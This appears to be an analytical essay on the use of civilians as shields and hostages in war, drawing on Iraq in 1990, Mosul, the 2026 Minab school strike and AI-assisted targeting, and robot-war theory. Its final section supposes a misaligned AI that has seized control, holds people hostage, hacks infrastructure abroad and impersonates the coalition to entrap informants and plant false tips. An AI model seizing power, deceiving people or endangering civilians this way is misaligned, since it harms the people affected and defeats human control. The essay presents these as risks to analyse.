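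Holding the captives brought Saddam attention and drew former leaders to Baghdad, including Edward Heath of Britain and Willy Brandt of West Germany, who took some of the captives home. But it also angered the public in the countries whose support he wanted to weaken, especially after Iraqi television showed him patting a frightened British boy in August. The American-led military buildup continued, and on November 29 the UN Security Council authorized force if Iraq had not left Kuwait by January 15.

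Saddam announced on December 6 that all the foreigners could leave, apparently hoping to weaken support for a war. The bombing began six weeks later. Taking hostages didn't prevent the war, but it remains unknown whether hostages held at the targets would have deterred the bombing, because none were there when it began.

Civilian deaths did restrain the attackers later in that war. On February 13, 1991, American bombs killed more than 400 civilians in the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which US planners had taken for a command post. Senior American officers then began to review targets in the city themselves, and few strikes on central Baghdad followed. Iraq got more protection from those deaths than from the foreigners it had placed at targets, though by then the attackers had hit most of their intended targets in Baghdad.

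### Human shields in Mosul

Islamic State, the extremist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, used civilians as shields on a far larger scale when Iraqi forces and an American-led coalition attacked Mosul in October 2016. UN investigators reported that its fighters forced thousands of families from nearby villages into the city, kept civilians in buildings they fought from, and shot people who tried to escape. On one day in June 2017, the fighters killed at least 163 people fleeing a single neighborhood.

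The attackers still took the city after nine months. The UN documented at least 2,521 civilian deaths, and the Associated Press later estimated 9,000 to 11,000. Using civilians as shields probably slowed the attack and certainly made it deadlier, but the attackers wanted the city too much to stop.

Civilian shields can also fail because the attacker does not know the civilians are there. In the deadliest known coalition strike, on March 17, 2017, an American aircraft bombed a house in the al-Jadida district to kill two snipers on the roof. At least 105 civilians sheltering in and around the house died. US investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had stored inside, but residents disputed this. The investigators also said that nobody planning the strike had known the civilians were there.

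### The school in Minab

The most disputed recent case took place on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, when at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. Teachers had announced the school was closing because of the war, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children.

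A compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards stood near the school. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the missiles' intended point of impact. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House rejected the findings, and the Pentagon has not published its own investigation.

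News reports differ on which crime the mission meant. Gulf News quotes a UN statement about "indiscriminate attacks" that covers Minab and a second strike the same day in Lamerd. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes a charge of making a civilian object the object of an attack. The difference would matter in a trial because a planner who honestly believed the building was a naval base did not mean to attack a school, but may still have broken the duty to check.

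#### What AI had to do with it

The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and suggests targets. According to Bloomberg's sources, as EconoTimes summarizes them, old military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some officers trusted the recommendations too much, and the specialists who assess harm to civilians never looked at the site.

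The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) is overstated, since the article lists outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff alongside reliance on the software. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that such systems mostly worked as programmed and that their users may have been unable to keep up.

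Some of the evidence points even more strongly to human choices. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, citing CNN, says the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency". An official quoted by KEYT, an American television station, said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says Anthropic's AI model Claude worked alongside Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, so responsibility could be divided differently between software and people once the Pentagon publishes its report.

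Speed probably made the error more likely, whoever was responsible for it. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. If 1% of the records for those targets had been out of date, 130 strikes would have hit the wrong thing. A check that caught nine out of ten such errors would have reduced this to 13.

#### What it means for shields

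There is no sign that Iran put the children at Minab deliberately to shield the compound. But the case shows that civilians give no protection if the attacker has them recorded as soldiers. Shields work only if the attacker knows about them, which Iraq ensured in 1990 by inviting television crews.

The protection also depends on policies that can change with an election, so a ruler who counted on American restraint in 2024 could have been badly wrong two years later. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon began a program in 2022 to map where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told her that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm.

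The bombing of Iran continued after Minab, unlike the strikes on central Baghdad after Amiriyah. US Central Command did tighten its procedures and expand its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. That could help, since software can compare an old record with a recent satellite image much faster than a person can. However, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. The benefit will depend on whether commanders use the saved time to check each target or to strike more of them.

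### When the ruler doesn't need the population

Automation could make some attacks less deadly, because an arms factory run by robots may have nobody inside when it is bombed. If a coalition sees a crowd at such a factory or at a launch site, it can reasonably suspect that the ruler sent them, since they have no jobs there. A state without workers would have to visibly move civilians to its military sites to use them as shields, unless it had built the sites in a city.

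The ruler also loses less if civilians used as shields die, because machines do the work and the fighting. The coalition's voters may still care about those people as much as before, so the ruler can gain from keeping them in danger. The coalition's best response is to find targets that few people live near, such as chip plants outside the cities, and to use weapons that do little damage around them.

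Automation makes hostage threats more believable because machines might obey within minutes an order to kill thousands of civilians, which people sometimes refuse to do. In August 1944 Dietrich von Choltitz, the German commander of Paris, did not carry out Hitler's order to leave the city in ruins, though historians doubt his flattering account of why. Machines can also guard many people without pay or relief, so a ruler could hold a whole city hostage, rather than the thousands of foreigners Saddam Hussein held.

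Even so, the ruler gives up leverage by killing hostages. If half of them die on the first day, the coalition has fewer left to save and more reason to think the rest will die too. The ruler would probably do better to kill a few and threaten the others, or to cut off water to one district and offer to restore it. A coalition that expected this could store food, medicine and water equipment near the border before the war, but it would still have to get them past the drones.

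Blackouts and blockades would hurt civilians long before they stopped the machines, which can draw on generators and stored parts. The more drones the defender has stockpiled, the less military advantage an attacker gains by destroying the power station, while the expected civilian deaths stay the same. An attack that would be lawful against an army without stockpiles may therefore be unlawful against a well-stocked automated force.

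Most rulers care about their families and probably about the officials, soldiers or ethnic group that brought them to power. They may also take foreigners hostage, as Saddam Hussein did, because a coalition government will find it harder to ignore threats to its own citizens. The coalition can reduce that risk by telling its citizens to leave early, but their sudden departure would warn the ruler of an attack.

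### Gartzke's argument that robot war endangers civilians

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues in *Blood and robots* (2019) that automation will make attacking civilians more tempting. He builds on Fearon's bargaining theory, in which one cause of war is that the two sides disagree about who would win and how much each is willing to suffer. Fighting settles the disagreement by showing both sides which of them is stronger and how much each will endure.

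A battle between machines shows which side has the better machines, but it reveals little about how much either side is willing to suffer. The losing side has lost equipment it bought to be expendable, and it can build more robots instead of giving in. To force a decision on an important issue, the winner has to threaten something the loser values more, and with no soldiers on the battlefield, that may mean civilians.

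If only one side has robots, the other side has a similar problem. Destroying the machines achieves little because factories replace them. Gartzke expects the weaker side to attack the stronger side's leaders, supplies, allies and finally its population. One of his examples is Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 Americans persuaded President Bill Clinton to withdraw.

The historical evidence for this shift comes mainly from the Second World War. Britain and the United States invested in bombers partly to avoid another war in the trenches. They planned to hit military targets, found that their crews usually missed, and, as Gartzke points out, ended up deliberately killing civilians by bombing cities.

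#### How well it fits an automated dictatorship

Gartzke's reasoning assumes that the side with robots is trying to protect its people. This fits the United States, but not a dictator who automated the army to stop depending on the people. Gartzke allows for this, noting that sparing civilians makes military sense when their government doesn't much value their lives.

This argument implies that the coalition's own civilians are in more danger. Their governments care about them and may lose elections if they are harmed, so a regime that couldn't defeat the coalition's forces would have good reason to attack the coalition's cities. It could send long-range drones or disable hospitals and water systems with cyberattacks. Gartzke would therefore expect the defender to be more tempted to attack civilians, even though it is the automated side.

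Iran's behavior in 2026 supports part of this. Unable to stop the bombing, Iran attacked bases, shipping, data centers and the Gulf states. But it mostly applied economic pressure instead of trying to kill as many civilians as possible. It also had many human opponents within reach, so its choices don't show what a state would do if it had none within reach.

Ukraine is a weak test for the same reason. Russia has bombed cities and power stations throughout the war while hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were at the front, so a shortage of military targets can't explain the bombing. Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh's study of Pakistan is a closer test. It found that American drone strikes pushed militants to move their operations into cities, where they were harder to strike and closer to civilians. The militants couldn't reach the drones' pilots, who were thousands of kilometers away.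 An automated state's opponents, however, would be governments, which have much more to lose from killing civilians than the militants did.

The other weakness is the assumption that attacking civilians makes governments yield. Gartzke credits the atomic bombs with changing the minds of Japan's leaders, but the studies by Pape and by Horowitz and Reiter found little evidence that hurting civilians has this effect. Even so, governments have often bombed civilians when it didn't help, because they were frustrated and had the bombers. A coalition that had spent a year destroying robots without result might do the same, making a legal argument for each step as it expanded its targets from factories to the power grid and then to cities.

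But Gartzke also suggests that if military power comes from factories rather than people, a winner gains more by capturing or destroying the factories than by driving out the population. In older wars, the victor had a reason to weaken a population that could raise another army. A coalition fighting an automated state has no such reason, provided it can find the factories and keep them shut.

### Civilians who help the intervention

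Some people in the country would want the coalition to win. They could send it information, sabotage equipment, or rise up if the machines around them failed.

Information is the easiest help for civilians to give. A launcher that moves every few hours is hard to find by satellite, but a farmer who sees it drive into a barn can report it in a minute. Ukrainians have reported Russian positions since 2022 through a government chatbot and friends outside the occupied areas. Russian soldiers responded by searching phones at checkpoints. Reporting also carries a legal risk, because under the Red Cross guidance, a civilian who passes on tactical information for a particular attack may be taking a direct part in hostilities and can become a lawful target while doing so.

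Automation removes many of the most useful informants. Spies have usually relied on officers, clerks, engineers and guards, who know what is planned. If machines do those jobs, most civilians can report only what they see from the road. A few may still repair the machines or maintain their software, and one of them could tell the coalition more than thousands of other civilians.

Sabotage has the same limits. In early 2022 Belarusian railway workers and activists damaged signaling equipment to slow Russian trains on their way to Ukraine. The railway workers among them knew which cabinets to burn. The authorities shot and wounded some saboteurs during arrests, courts imposed long prison sentences, and Belarus extended the death penalty to attempted acts of terrorism. People who had never worked in an automated depot wouldn't know what to break, and guard drones might see them coming. But a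 country has thousands of kilometers of power lines and data cables, and nobody can watch every meter of them. Civilians without expertise could also hang nets, block roads or paint over cameras, though this would take courage.

#### How surveillance limits this help

Iran shows how a government can respond to an attack even without an automated army. UN News (2025) reported that after the June 2025 strikes the authorities arrested more than 330 Kurds and many Arabs, deported hundreds of thousands of Afghans, and accused members of the Baha'i religious minority of spying for Israel. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* records a sharp rise in executions in 2025. A government that arrests people by ethnic group punishes many who did nothing to help its enemy, though some of the people Iran targeted may have helped Israel.

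The bombing could make this worse. In March, *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran's Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (Center for Human Rights in Iran, 2026) reported the UN mission's warning that Iranians were caught between the war and repression on an unprecedented scale. People who might have welcomed the end of the government had to worry about both bombs and the police. After a strike like the one on Minab, some would also be less willing to help the country that launched it.

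Automated surveillance would find more informants but would also flag many innocent people. Suppose a country has ten million adults, 1,000 of whom are sending information to the coalition, and its software flags 99% of the informants and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 informants and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be an informant.

A police force that has to question every suspect would need months to work through that list. A ruler who didn't need the population could cut off all 100,000 phones, or arrest everyone on the list if machines could guard the prisoners. The software's false alarms would turn more people against the ruler, but they might not be able to do much without a way to communicate. The coalition could smuggle in satellite terminals and radios, as long as the drones couldn't trace their signals to the users.

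The coalition also has a duty to people who take such risks. In 1991 the Gulf War coalition left Iraqi rebels to face the army alone. An informant in an automated state would reasonably worry about the intervention stopping halfway, because the state would still have the camera recordings.

### If a misaligned AI is in control

An AI would have different reasons than a human ruler to spare or harm people. A ruler usually wants people to govern and may hope for a comfortable exile. A misaligned AI might not care about people at all, and if so, they could be useful to it mainly because other governments don't want them to die. It would then have a strong reason to keep them alive and close to its data centers for as long as it expected an attack.

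The coalition would find an AI's threats harder to judge than a human ruler's. In the earlier example, the value of stopping depended on the gap between a 60% chance of killing and a 5% chance. To judge a ruler, a coalition can study decades of speeches, purges and broken promises. An AI that had recently taken over might have no such record, or a false one. If the coalition believed that the AI would get rid of people as soon as it no longer needed them, it would have little reason to trust a promise to spare them, so the threat would give it little reason to stop. If the coalition believed that the AI only wanted to run its computers undisturbed, it could accept the promise much more easily.

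An AI with good hackers could also take hostages abroad. It might gain control of hospital equipment, chemical plants or water systems in the coalition's countries and threaten to cause accidents there. Threatening the coalition's own citizens would avoid the main weakness of threatening a foreign population, which is that the coalition's voters may not care enough about it. The coalition could reduce the danger by disconnecting such systems before the war or keeping people ready to run them by hand.

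The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, so the threat of prison might influence officials who help the AI but not the AI itself. The coalition's soldiers and leaders would still be answerable for what they did to civilians. They couldn't justify a disproportionate strike by saying that the AI endangered the whole world, because the proportionality test weighs the military advantage expected from the attack, not the importance of the cause, against the expected harm to civilians. Governments that believed they were fighting for human survival might ignore that limit. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, which suggests that the law is uncertain in such cases.

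The AI running the defense could find civilians who wanted to help the coalition by posing as the coalition itself. Secret police have long posed as foreign agents to catch traitors, but each officer can run only a few such deceptions. An AI could hold thousands of convincing conversations at once, offering help in the coalition's name and noting who accepted. It could also pose as civilians and send the coalition false tips, for example by giving the address of a crowded school and claiming that launchers were hidden in the basement.
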